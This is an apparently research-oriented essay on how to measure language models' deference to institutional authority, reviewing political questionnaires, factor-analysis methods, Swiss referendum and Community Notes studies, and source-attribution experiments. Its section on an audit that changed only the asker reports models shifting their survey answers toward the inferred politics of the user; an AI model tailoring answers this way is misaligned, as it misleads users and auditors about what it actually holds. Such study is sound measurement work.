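The designers of a fixed-axis test decide what each answer means before any model has answered. They write statements, assign each one to an axis, and choose which side agreement counts toward. The best-known test is the Political Compass, a public website with 62 statements and two axes. The economic axis runs from left to right and the social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. The site does not publish its formula, but Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred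 Auditor*, coded the statements by hand. They gave "strongly agree" 2 points, "agree" 1, "disagree" −1 and "strongly disagree" −2, and averaged the results:

score = (1/n) × Σ (direction × answer)

An item's direction is +1 if agreeing with it is right-wing and −1 if agreeing is left-wing. Strongly agreeing with "The freer the market, the freer the people" adds 2 to the sum, and strongly agreeing that land should not be a commodity subtracts 2.

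The mix of statements affects the score. Törnberg and Schimmel coded 36 statements as right-wing, 20 as left-wing and 6 as neither, so a model that chose "agree" every time would score (36 − 20) / 62 = +0.26, slightly right of center, even if it had no political lean.

Reweighting the statements could correct that imbalance, but the test still could not measure deference, because it never varies what an institution says. At best, a questionnaire could serve as a proxy if models that score high on some axis also defer more.

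### Respecting authority and believing it

The most likely proxies for deference to institutional authority are the Political Compass social axis, the authority axis of a similar online quiz called SapplyValues, and the F-scale, which the philosopher Theodor Adorno and his colleagues published in 1950 to measure authoritarian attitudes.

| Statement | Test | What agreement expresses |
|---|---|---|
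| "All authority should be questioned." | Political Compass, social axis | Suspicion of authority in general |
| Some people must command and others obey | Political Compass, social axis | Support for hierarchy |
| "Mandatory IDs should be used to ensure public safety." | SapplyValues, authority axis | Support for state power |
| "Obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues children should learn." | F-scale | A view on raising children |
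| The country needs devoted leaders more than laws and programs | F-scale | Faith in individuals |
| We should heed climate science's warnings about economic growth | Political Compass, economic axis | Trust in scientists, and doubts about growth |

None of the first five items concerns whether to believe a claim because of who made it. A strict father may demand obedience at home but believe nothing the health ministry publishes, and a civil liberties lawyer may oppose mandatory IDs but accept the statistics office's inflation figure without question. The F-scale item about leaders even ranks them above laws and programs, so someone who trusts institutions has a reason to reject it.

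Of the 62 statements on the Political Compass, only the one about climate recommends listening to an expert source, and agreeing with it counts toward the economic left. A model that agreed only out of deference to climate scientists would therefore appear to have left-wing economic views.

### What the Political Compass social axis tracks

The social axis may not track attitudes to authority either. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the Political Compass, SapplyValues and the 70-statement 8values quiz, ten times each. The later version of their audit lists 33 models, adding seven entries that took the tests under ten different wordings of the instructions, though two of those models were already among the 26. Of the 33, 31 landed in the libertarian-left quarter of the Political Compass.

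The three tests agreed closely on economics, with correlations above 0.9. The Political Compass's social axis correlated at −0.64 with SapplyValues' measure of cultural progressivism, which covers topics such as religion, drugs and sexuality. Models that scored as more libertarian on the Political Compass tended to score as more progressive on SapplyValues. The social axis's correlation with SapplyValues' authority axis was only 0.05. For instance, GPT-5 and Grok 4 have nearly the same social score on the Political Compass (−6.1 and −5.8), but their authority scores on SapplyValues are 1.7 and −4.4.

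A weakness of the near-zero correlation is that the models barely differ in their authority scores. All except Grok 4 fall between −0.4 and 2.1. Without Grok 4, the published averages give a correlation of about −0.2. So the audit shows that the social axis mostly reflects cultural attitudes, but it gives little evidence about how the axis would behave among models whose views on authority vary more.

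Sakhawat and colleagues also compared two Llama 3 models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The progressivism score rose from 0 to 2.2 in the smaller model and from −3.1 to 2.8 in the larger one. The authority score stayed at 0.33 in the smaller model and rose only from 0.67 to 1.33 in the larger one. The comparison covers only two models, but it suggests that this training can change cultural attitudes a lot while barely changing attitudes to authority.

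A model's questionnaire score may also be a poor predictor of its behavior on other tasks. When the 26 models rated the political slant of 1,063 news articles, their questionnaire scores did not significantly predict their errors. One relationship came close to significance (p = 0.066), and a sample of 26 models could easily miss a moderate one. Still, anyone using an authority score to predict how a model treats official claims would first have to show that the two are related.

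### Authoritarian attitudes in English and Mandarin

*Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2025) used three tests for authoritarian leanings. In one, eight models rated the F-scale's 30 statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 6 (agree strongly), in both English and Mandarin. In English, the averages ranged from 1.89 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 2.79 for Llama 4 Maverick, all below the midpoint of 3.5. Every model scored higher in Mandarin, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them. Llama 4 Maverick's score rose the most, to 3.86, about the average for people in the 1950s.

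The second measure, FavScore, consists of 39 questions about a national leader, adapted from opinion polls, with answers rescaled to run from −1 (unfavorable) to 1 (favorable). The models answered them for the leaders of 197 countries. In English, DeepSeek V3 gave authoritarian leaders an average of 0.02 and democratic leaders 0.20. In Mandarin the averages were 0.15 and 0.20, so most of the gap disappeared. The gap also narrowed for most other models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash or Grok 3 Beta. Grok refused 68% of the questions in Mandarin.

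Finally, the models named role models for 222 nationalities. About 38% of the names in English were political figures, and another model acting as judge classified 36% of those as authoritarian. In Mandarin the shares were 45% and 42%. The wording accounted for part of this result, since a model may take "role model" to mean somebody famous. In a smaller test on 20 countries, defining the term as a person with admirable values cut DeepSeek's authoritarian share in English from 33% to 19%, but Llama's share in Mandarin stayed at about two thirds.

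Deference is one possible explanation for the shift in Mandarin. If the Mandarin training text contains more Chinese government statements, a model that had learned to repeat official positions would rate authoritarian leaders higher in that language. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest state-aligned content or translation effects as causes. But a model could also pick up the same ratings from the opinions of ordinary Mandarin speakers, and none of the three measures varies what a government has said to help distinguish these explanations.

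A simpler explanation is that the models agree with more things in Mandarin. Agreement always raises the F-scale score, so a general tendency to agree would look like authoritarianism. Ministral-8B fits this explanation, because it rated both democratic and authoritarian leaders much higher in Mandarin. GPT-4o does not, because its ratings rose for authoritarian leaders and fell for democratic ones.

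FavScore's closest question to deference is whether the government under a given leader can be trusted to do what is right most of the time. This measures trust in the government's conduct, which can differ from trust in its factual claims. For example, a citizen may think the government is corrupt and still accept its weather warnings. FavScore also averages the answer with 38 others, including one about whether the leader is likeable.

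### Adding an axis beside party

A different approach keeps the partisan axis and adds another. Peng and colleagues computed their partisan score from repeated answers, each of which they had coded as Democratic (D), Republican (R) or neutral:

score = (D − R) / N × (1 − H / log₂ 3)

N is the number of answers and H is their entropy, which is 0 if all the answers fall in one category and log₂ 3 if they divide evenly among the three. A model with eight Democratic answers and two Republican ones scores 0.6 × 0.54 = 0.33, so inconsistency moves its score toward the center. Scores for the 41 models with enough valid answers ranged from −0.39 to 1.00, with an average of 0.23.

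The study's other axis, sociopolitical engagement, includes five pairs of statements about disputed political facts. The study could have made more use of these pairs to separate accuracy from party. Two of the answers it counts as true are awkward for Republicans, such as that Joe Biden legitimately won the 2020 election, and three are awkward for Democrats, such as that Biden had classified documents in his garage. A model that always sided with one party would get two or three right, so only a model that followed something other than party would get all five. The average was 2.75, close to what guessing would give.

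The climate questions are harder to interpret. Under the coding in the study's appendix, a model gets the most points on one question for being extremely sure that global warming is *not* happening, and the most on the other for being very worried about it. If Peng and colleagues used that coding, a model that agreed with climate scientists could get the same score as one that rejected everything they say.

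The engagement axis, though described as nonpartisan, was also related to the partisan axis. Peng and colleagues grouped 34 models into four clusters by their engagement scores, and cluster membership was associated with partisan orientation (p = 0.042). For example, most center-right models were in the cluster with low concern about global issues.

*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, July 2026) showed that such axes can be strongly linked. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues gave seven models the 70 statements of 8values, ten times under each of 12 political personas and ten times with no persona, for 63,700 responses. The persona explained 88% of the variation on the economic axis and 93% on the society axis, which runs from tradition to progress. The choice of model explained less than 3% of either. Sakhawat and colleagues had found that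 the choice of model explained over 90%, because they varied only the wording of the instructions and assigned no personas.

A follow-up used four personas that specified views on economics and government power but not on tradition or progress. Each model's society score still varied across the personas, by 32 to 62 points out of 100 depending on the model, compared with 50 to 83 points on the economic axis. Every model scored in the traditional half of the society axis with the authoritarian right-wing persona and in the progressive half with the other three.

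Bućan and colleagues can't tell whether the link between these positions comes from the models or from the questionnaire. Many 8values statements count toward several axes, so an answer about one topic can change the score on another. If such a test had a deference axis, a persona that made a model more right-wing might also change its deference score, either because of associations in the model or because of how the designers weighted the statements.

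### An audit that changed only the asker

Most of these studies also assume that it doesn't matter who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel tested this assumption in April 2026 on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They began with a standard audit that gave the models no information about the asker and included the Political Compass, 25 questions from a Pew quiz that sorts people into political types, and 1,540 questions from Pew surveys. For each survey question, they measured how far the model's answers would have to move along the response scale to match those of Democrats and those of Republicans, to see which party was closer. All six models leaned left on all three tests.

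They then asked each model the 500 survey questions with the largest party gaps, along with the other two tests, under six conditions, which brought the total to 30,990 responses. Only the sentence before the question changed, for example to "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

| Who is asking | Survey answers closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
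| A university researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the above |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Five of the six models also crossed to the right side of the Political Compass for the conservative asker. GPT-5, for example, went from −1.07 to 0.47. GPT-4o only moved closer to the center, from −1.12 to −0.50. The pattern was the same, but with smaller shifts, when the askers were researchers from the progressive Center for American Progress and the conservative Heritage Foundation, both think tanks.

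The conservative cue moved the survey answers about eight times as far as the progressive one (0.081 against 0.010, where 1 is the greatest possible distance). All six models showed this asymmetry (p = 0.031, the lowest value this test can produce with six models). Part of the asymmetry arises because models that already answer like Democrats on three quarters of the questions can't move much further left.

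Törnberg and Schimmel propose that the models already assume a left-leaning asker when none is named. They asked the models to pick the answer the asker wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan questions. The models picked the Democratic option 75% of the time when no asker was stated, 87% for the progressive asker and 19% for the conservative one. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of descriptions, usually because of the multiple-choice format.

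Some of the results fit this explanation less well. The models placed the imagined researcher at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle. A model may instead treat a researcher's question as a request for the correct answer, and treat the Democratic option as correct. The answers also stayed close to the default when the asker was an ordinary American, a retiree or a student doing homework. If the left lean came mainly from trying to please an academic, it should have shrunk more when the asker was a retiree.

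The models might also have treated "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that a model with stable views should shift less under such an instruction, yet the models that started furthest left moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80). This is weak evidence, because if the cue moved every model to the same position, those that started further left would move further whatever the cause. The think-tank conditions are better evidence, because the answers still shifted when the user said "I'm a researcher at the Heritage Foundation", which does not tell the model to adopt any view.

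An auditor who reads a model's default answers as its own position can mistake user sycophancy for partisan lean, and could mistake it for deference in the same way. Suppose a model takes a multiple-choice question about vaccines to come from a researcher, guesses that researchers want the health agency's answer, and gives it. The auditor would record deference to the agency, although the model might answer differently to a user who calls the agency corrupt. Törnberg and Schimmel did not vary any official position, so nobody can tell from their data how often this happens.

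The think-tank conditions raise a further problem for experiments on deference. An institution's name in a prompt can identify the source of a claim, but it can also suggest who is reading the answer. If a model agrees more with a claim when the prompt mentions the Heritage Foundation, it may be deferring to the foundation's judgment or only tailoring its answer to the foundation's staff.

### What a deference score would require

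To measure deference, a questionnaire needs two versions of each claim, one in which a named institution supports the claim and one in which it opposes it. The score is the average difference in agreement between the two versions. A model's habit of agreeing with everything mostly cancels out, because it raises agreement with both. The claims should be factual, so that the score reflects belief and not support for a policy. They should also follow the four-cell design, so that official claims do not all favor one party.

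Neutral answers need to be treated separately, because a model that answers "neutral" to both versions of a claim gets a deference score of zero, the same as a model that firmly rejects the claim whatever the institution says. In the study by Bućan and colleagues, Qwen3.6 Max Preview with no persona chose "neutral" for 82% of the statements, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did so for only 6%.

The test also has to vary whether the asker trusts the institution. Let d be a model's deference, and let s be how far its answers shift toward the asker's stated view of the institution. The measured difference is d + s when the asker says she trusts the institution and d − s when she says she distrusts it. If the two results are 60 and 10 points, d is (60 + 10) / 2 = 35 points and s is (60 − 10) / 2 = 25. A model that only shifts toward the asker's view would show opposite results, such as 25 and −25,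 which average zero. An auditor who tested that model only with trusting askers would mistake the 25 points for deference.

This calculation assumes that the two askers shift the model's answers by equal amounts in opposite directions, but the eightfold asymmetry that Törnberg and Schimmel found suggests they may not. Including an asker with no stated opinion partly tests this assumption. If the shifts are equal and the model does not treat that asker as leaning either way, the result should be close to 35 points. A result of 55 would mean either that the shifts are unequal or that the model answered as if the asker trusted the institution.

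The designers would still have to show that the new axis measures something the other axes do not. Its correlation with those axes would be informative only if models' deference scores varied enough, which their authority scores on SapplyValues did not. Instructing a model to rely on official sources should raise its deference score without changing its partisan score. If both changed, the designers could repeat the test with new claims. If the partisan shift disappeared, the original claims probably caused it, but if it persisted, that would suggest that the model itself links trust in institutions with one party.

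## Finding axes in models' answers

Researchers can ask many models many questions, look for answers that go together, and then decide what the pattern means, rather than choosing the axes in advance. A dimension inferred this way is called a latent axis. If models that accept the health agency's claims also tended to accept those of the statistics office and the central bank, whichever party the claims favored, deference could show up as an axis even if nobody planned to measure it. As of December 2026, no known study has found a deference axis in language models' answers, and most of the questions researchers have asked could not have revealed one.

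### From a table of answers to a named axis

The analysis starts with a table that has one row per model and one column per question. Suppose 50 models rate 100 claims from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researcher standardizes each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that questions don't count for more just because their answers are more spread out.

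The next step is to replace the 100 columns with a few axes. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, which is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Factor analysis instead assumes that a few underlying traits produce the answers:

answer to question j = λ_j1 × F1 + λ_j2 × F2 + … + e_j

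F1 and F2 are a model's positions on the traits, and the loadings λ show how strongly each trait is linked to question j. The last term, e_j, covers everything specific to that question, including random error. PCA has no such term, so the quirks of individual questions affect its components. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that capability estimates that ignore this error fit the benchmarks they are based on too closely and predict new ones less well.

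Then the researcher has to decide how many axes to keep. Even a table of random numbers has a first component, because some columns will correlate by chance. In parallel analysis, she generates a few hundred random tables of the same size and keeps only the real components that are larger than their counterparts in, say, 95% of the random tables. This guards against noise, but it doesn't always give a usable number. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) reports that when several models answered the same questionnaire on learning habits, parallel analysis gave four factors for Gemini's answers and seven for LLaMa's.

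PCA picks components to capture variance, so they need not match any trait. After deciding how many axes to keep, the researcher can rotate them. Every rotation fits the answers equally well, so she picks one in which each question depends mostly on a single axis. Some rotation methods keep the axes at right angles, while others, such as oblimin, let them correlate. Allowing correlation is useful here because deference and partisan lean may well be correlated.

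Finally, the researcher reads the questions with the highest loadings and names the axis. The name is only a hypothesis. An axis called "deference" should predict how models outside the table respond to official claims that were not in it. Above all, when an institution reverses its position, models at the high end of the axis should change their answers more than models at the low end.

### Why a large first component can mislead

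Suppose researchers already have two scores for each model, one for partisan lean and one for deference, both standardized to a variance of 1. Across models, the two scores have a correlation of r. A weighted sum a × lean + b × deference, with a² + b² = 1, has a variance of 1 + 2abr. If r is positive, this is largest when a and b are equal, where it comes to 1 + r. The total variance is 2, so the first component's share is

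(1 + r) / 2.

When lean and deference have a correlation of 0.8, the first component explains 90% of the variance, and when the correlation is 0.2, it explains 60%. In both cases it weights the two equally. A model that is one standard deviation further left than average and one standard deviation less deferential therefore scores zero on it, as does a model that is average on both. Only the second component, the difference between the two scores, distinguishes these models. A researcher who dropped it because it explained only 10% of the variance could no longer separate deference from lean.

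The 60% is also only 10 points above the 50% that uncorrelated scores would give. Factor analysis gives lower figures. If lean and deference both reflected one shared trait to the same degree, that trait would account for a share of each score's variance equal to their correlation, r, which is 80% in the first case and 20% in the second.

Even the 80% would not prove that there is one trait. Companies that train their models to trust mainstream sources might also happen to employ raters who lean left, and the two scores would rise together although either could change without the other. Model size could also drive both scores. Kearns found that when researchers apply factor analysis to benchmark scores, the dominant factor seems to be largely a proxy for model size. Larger models know more, so they will agree with more of the official claims that are true, and if they also lean further left,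 size alone would link the scores.

### Claims that never separate the two

Rotation can't solve this problem if the official claims in the table all have the same partisan coding and the claims that contradict the official position all have the opposite one. Suppose that, relative to the average model, a model's agreement with a claim rises by d points if the claim is official and falls by d points if it contradicts the official position. Agreement rises by a further p points if the claim is left-coded and falls by p points if it is right-coded. Model A mostly leans left (p = 30, d = 10), while model B mostly defers (p = 10, d = 30).

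| Type of claim | Effect on agreement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, left-coded | d + p | +40 | +40 |
| Contrary, right-coded | −d − p | −40 | −40 |
| Official, right-coded | d − p | −20 | +20 |
| Official, no party gap | d | +10 | +30 |
| Left-coded, no official position | p | +30 | +10 |

If a test contains only the first two types, the models give the same answers to everything. The table then contains only the sum d + p, and no rotation can separate d from p. Adding official right-coded claims makes it possible to separate them.

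But a standard rotation could still settle on the wrong axes. It aligns each axis with questions whose answers vary together, so if lean and deference are independent and vary equally, one axis will follow the official left-coded claims (d + p) and the other the official right-coded ones (d − p), neither of which measures deference alone. To correct this, the test also needs the last two types in the table, such as an agency's estimate of last year's rainfall and a partisan preference on which no institution has taken a position. The estimate should be one that the model couldn't have known already, or agreement with it will measure knowledge. Alternatively, the researcher can use confirmatory factor analysis, which involves specifying in advance which questions belong to which trait and checking how well that structure fits the answers.

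### What 45 questionnaires had in common

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models, on personality, emotions, values, well-being and other subjects. To stop the longest questionnaires from dominating, they reduced each one to a single score per model, using the first factor or component of its items. Then they ran PCA on the standardized scores. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance, the second 12.0% and the third 6.8%. In random data of the same size, the first component would explain only about 8%, so scores on the different questionnaires are correlated more than chance would produce.

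The first component appears to reflect, in part, how readily a model claims to have experiences. Plisiecki and colleagues call it the "Pinocchio dimension". They also asked the models to answer as a typical human would, because a model that won't describe itself as anxious may have no trouble describing a person that way. Answers to many items varied less from model to model under this instruction. Plisiecki and colleagues built a score from those items, and it correlated at 0.86 with the first component.

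They also had three psychology interns, who did not know the hypothesis, rate the content of 300 items. Items about inner life tended to correlate positively with the component (standardized coefficient of 0.23), while socially desirable items tended to correlate negatively and more strongly (−0.41). Together, the six properties the interns rated explained only 22.1% of the differences between items, so most of what determines an item's place on the component is still unknown.

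The component has no obvious connection to institutions, but it matters for measuring deference with a questionnaire. Its correlation with 32 of the 45 scores was above 0.5 in absolute value. The 45 included scales of right-wing authoritarianism and belief in conspiracies, and a model's score on either might partly reflect its willingness to describe itself as a person with attitudes.

The study could also have missed a deference factor. For the authoritarianism scale, parallel analysis kept three factors, but Plisiecki and colleagues carried only the first forward, which accounted for about 20% of the variation in the items. Any factor for trusting official statements may have been in the remaining variation.

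One of the 45 questionnaires has eight items about "gavagai", an invented word. For these items, Plisiecki and colleagues cite a 2020 paper titled "A valid and reliable measure of nothing". Parallel analysis found two factors in the models' answers to these items. So an axis can pass parallel analysis because models answer in consistent ways, even when the questions measure nothing.

### Authority in models' moral judgments

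Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed, divides moral intuitions into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. American conservatives give more weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity than liberals do. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models rate how wrong the behavior was in each of 116 short scenes and ran PCA on the ratings. The first component mostly reflected loyalty, and the second contrasted sanctity with fairness and liberty.

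Authority was hard to separate from loyalty and sanctity, so it did not have its own axis. Models that judged offenses against authority harshly also tended to judge offenses against the other two harshly. Even a separate authority axis would have measured obedience, as the authority items on the political questionnaires do. In one of the scenes, for example, a girl takes the car after her curfew against her father's orders.

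Kirgis also found that the larger and more capable models of nearly every provider were further from the average American, scoring lower on concern for loyalty and authority. If those models also answer more accurately about the facts that agencies publish, they would score low on moral authority while agreeing with official claims more often. A researcher who used the moral score as a proxy for deference would then rank the models in reverse order.

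### Swiss referendums and the government's advice

Switzerland offers a more direct comparison, because the government publishes a recommendation before each national referendum. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, first gave 66 models the Smartvote questionnaire, which helps Swiss voters find candidates who share their views. The axes came from the answers of 184 members of parliament. The first component put the parties almost exactly in their usual left-right order, and the models all landed in one small region on the center-left. Taking the axes from politicians gets around the shortage of models, but it can't reveal an axis along which models differ and politicians don't.

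Barmettler then put 48 real referendums from March 2021 to March 2026 to nine leading models, one of which refused nearly all of them in the main condition. The other eight no longer looked left-wing. On Smartvote their agreement with the parties had generally fallen from left to right, but on the referendums it was highest for the centrist Die Mitte and the center-right FDP. A model's position on the Smartvote axis did not predict whether it would vote with the left or the right (a rank correlation of −0.25, p = 0.55). A named axis ought to predict answers to new questions, and the left-right axis did not do so here, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

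The models also agreed with the government's recommendations on between 48% and 89% of votes. Barmettler attributes the high rates to centrism, because the centrist models agreed about as often with Die Mitte. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, matched the government on 89.1% of votes and the party on 88.4%. But Die Mitte is part of the government, and the two often recommend the same thing. Only the votes on which they disagreed could show which one a model was closer to, and the averages don't separate those votes from the rest.

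GPT-5.4's answers are a stronger argument against simple deference. It sided with the majority of voters on 47 of the 48 referendums. Since no model matched the government more than 89% of the time, GPT-5.4 must have gone against the government's advice at least six times, and it agreed with the voters on at least five of those. A model that always followed the government would not do that, but GPT-5.4 may have learned the results in training. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement with the voters on referendums held after a model's release, but for two of the models this check covers only eight referendums each.

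High agreement would not have proved deference either. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only three referendums and Mistral Large on eight, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. A model biased against change will agree with the government whenever the government opposes a proposal, whether or not the government's advice influences its vote. Separating this bias from deference would have required a version of the official booklet in which the government gave the opposite advice. Barmettler varied how much of the booklet the models were given but did not change the government's recommendations.

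### Other ways to get a false axis

Most of these studies test few models, and the models are related. The 50 in the study by Plisiecki and colleagues come from 16 providers. If 50 independent models showed a correlation of 0.2 between partisan lean and deference, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.08 to 0.45. If models from the same provider were effectively copies, there would be only 16 independent observations, and the interval would run from −0.33 to 0.63. The true uncertainty is somewhere in between, because models from one provider can differ a great deal. On the Pinocchio dimension, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.5.

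In the moral-foundations study, by contrast, models clustered by company, and 6 of the 21 models came from OpenAI. One company's training choices could account for much of an axis in a sample like that. Models can also be too similar to produce an axis. On Smartvote, the leading models from 19 families agreed with each other more than politicians from the same party did (92.3% against 88.6%). If every model deferred to the same high degree, deference might not show up as a latent axis.

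Agreement bias, which can pass for authoritarianism on the F-scale, also easily produces an axis. If every claim in the table states the official position, that axis will look like deference, so the table needs an equal number of claims that contradict it. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, describe the opposite risk on the Political Compass. In their design, a model that answers at random ends up at the center on average and is easy to mistake for a moderate.

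Refusals leave gaps in the table, and researchers usually fill them with a neutral or average value. This pulls the models that refuse most toward the middle on every question, which can by itself create an axis separating outspoken models from evasive ones. In the most extreme case, only two of the 50 models that Plisiecki and colleagues tested gave usable answers to a questionnaire on coping with stress, and the other 48 received the average score.

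Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, handle refusals in a separate step. They use item response theory, a relative of factor analysis that places models and questions on the same scale. The first stage estimates the probability that a model declines to answer question i:

P(decline) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_i(θ − β_i)))

Here θ is the model's position on the scale, β_i is the position at which declining becomes as likely as answering, and α_i determines how sharply the question separates models on either side of that point. The second stage estimates left-right lean from the remaining answers only. Wachter and colleagues conclude that ordinary models often avoid political questions more than they take sides, but the study tested only two ordinary models, plus left-wing and right-wing versions the researchers trained themselves. A study of deference would need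 the same separation, because a model can decline to contradict an agency without agreeing with it.

Wording can move the axes too, and an axis that appears under only some wordings reflects the prompt as much as the models. Debevc and colleagues gave eight models the Political Compass in 300 variations and found that the instructions, the language and the answer format all substantially influenced the scores. In the Swiss study, Mistral Large gave the same vote in all four national languages on only half of the referendums. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) compares preferences among policy proposals between real participants and participants simulated by models. Part of the separation between the simulated left and right depended on whether the prompt included each person's political self-placement.

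### Do people have a separate trust axis?

Because models learn from human writing, it would help to know whether people's trust in institutions is separate from their party. The evidence is mixed. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) tested how well language models predict people's survey answers. Institutional trust was among the easiest subjects to predict, with an accuracy above 60%, and the paper's explanation is that party identification largely determines those answers. That explanation fits the case where the correlation is 0.8 better than the one where it is 0.2.

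In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied which AI answers people on both sides of an issue approve of. To sort people into sides, they asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on controversial issues. The first principal component of those positions ran from liberal to conservative, and the second explained almost as much of the variation. Opinions on labor unions and the death penalty were least related to the liberal-conservative axis.

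The size of that second component is hard to trust, however, because each person answered only four of the 20 questions. Only 3 in 19 of the people who answered one question also answered any given other question. Filling the gaps with averages would shrink a true correlation of 0.5 to about 0.08 and make the components more equal in size. Stray and colleagues say that the clusters in their plot are an artifact of asking so few questions. They also chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and avoided factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing, so trust in experts had little chance to form an axis.

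Participants rated each AI answer on seven statements, such as whether it was fair, whether it was biased against their view and whether they could trust the AI. All seven ratings correlated positively, which suggests that trust in an AI can easily blend with approval of what it has just written. Trust in an agency may be just as hard to separate from agreement with its latest claim.

The best evidence for a second axis comes from Community Notes, the system in which users of the social network X write and rate corrections to misleading posts. X publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. To find out who usually disagrees, it predicts each rating as

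rating = average + rater effect + note effect + (rater's position × note's position)

and estimates everyone's position from the ratings alone. X uses one axis. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings with two axes, and they interpret the first as left-right politics and the second as trust in institutions.

They tested how many axes were needed by predicting ratings that the model had not seen. The first axis cut the typical error by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1, the second by another 0.019, and a third by less than 0.001. When they shuffled the ratings at random and fitted two axes, each accounted for half the variance, but the two together had no predictive power. The drop in prediction error therefore shows that the second axis in the real data is much more than noise, which its share of the variance could not have shown.

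The name of the trust axis is less secure, because Andreou and Sirivianos did not ask raters whether they trust institutions. They inferred it mainly from the topics at the far end of the axis, COVID and the war in Ukraine, where they see a divide between mainstream and skeptical views as well as between left and right. In a further test, they learned raters' positions from the other eight topics and used them to predict ratings on these two. The second axis learned from the eight topics improved the predictions considerably. But it correlated no more strongly with the trust axis from the main analysis than with the political one (0.26 in absolute value for both), so they acknowledge that the test does not show that the improvement came from trust.

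They also describe the second axis as largely independent of the first. For the notes, the method guarantees this because it rotates the axes to be at right angles. If trust and party are correlated, the second axis would contain only the part of trust that party doesn't explain.

### The nearest candidates among models

Nobody appears to have run the same analysis on models, although models already write Community Notes. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compares how left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters evaluate model-written and human-written notes, using the platform's single axis. Placing the notes on both axes would show whether the model-written ones appeal more to one end of the supposed trust axis, but not whether a model would have written something different if the agency had taken another view.

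*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports a factor called "Deference". Contreras wrote 300 questions about how language models behave, such as whether they add disclaimers or refuse too much, and gave each one to 25 models 30 times. Parallel analysis of 240 of the questions suggested 19 factors, but Contreras judged most of them to be artifacts of method and kept five. Models that score high on Deference describe themselves as staying within the scope of a request and withholding judgment. This is deference to the user's instructions, so a model could score high without accepting what government agencies publish.

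The factor was stable but did not predict behavior. It reappeared in both halves of the data, and few questions moved to another factor when Contreras removed one developer's models at a time. But when 151 people rated what the models wrote, their ratings of deference correlated at −0.10 with the models' descriptions of themselves. The ratings were fairly unreliable for this trait, so the study could have missed a moderate link. Even so, a model's claim that it trusts the health agency would be poor evidence that it does.

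To find institutional deference, a search would need different columns, each holding the models' deference scores for one claim. A deference score is how much more a model agrees with the claim when a named institution affirms it than when that institution denies it. The columns would have to cover institutions that appeal to different parties, such as a health agency, a central bank, the police and a newspaper.

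Factor analysis could then show whether deference to one institution correlates with deference to another, which an experiment on a single agency cannot. If the deference scores for all the institutions correlated at around 0.5, a general tendency to defer would be plausible. If deference to the health agency correlated at 0.7 with deference to the newspaper but at −0.3 with deference to the police, the main axis would again be partisan lean, this time in which institutions the models believed.

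## Experiments that change only the named source

The source effect, the change in a model's answer when only the named source changes, is the most direct measure of deference. The claim's content, its partisan coding and the model's existing knowledge all stay the same, so none of them can explain the change.

The design still needs controls. Many models tend to pick the first answer, or the last, regardless of its source. If one answer is more plausible, or the model already knows which is right, the source can make less difference. A forced choice may exaggerate a slight preference that the model would otherwise express as "I don't know". Adding any sentence to a prompt can also change the answer, even if the sentence carries no authority.

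### Two tables about Sarah Kim

Schuster and colleagues controlled for most of this in their experiment with fictional people and buildings. They took 373 invented entities and changed one detail at a time, which gave 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. In one pair, the two tables about a small business owner called Sarah Kim differ only in her date of birth, which is October 15, 1986 in one and August 14, 1987 in the other. When the tables had no sources, the 13 models chose the altered details between 49% and 54% of the time, so the two versions were about equally plausible.

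The sources were invented too. They were government bodies (such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights"), newspapers, private individuals and social media accounts. For each pair, the researchers took the probabilities p(A) and p(B) that a model gave to the two answer letters and rescaled them to add up to 1:

P(A) = p(A) / [p(A) + p(B)]

If x is the source of table A and y is the source of table B, the model's source preference is

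SP = P(A | tables from x and y) − P(A | tables with no source).

A model's preference for one type of source over another is the average of SP over all pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. Suppose that without sources a model gives answer A a probability of 0.80 when A's table comes first and 0.30 when it comes second. When the researcher names the registry as A's source and a private individual as B's, the probabilities rise to 0.90 and 0.50. SP is therefore 0.10 in the first order and 0.20 in the second, and the average is 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

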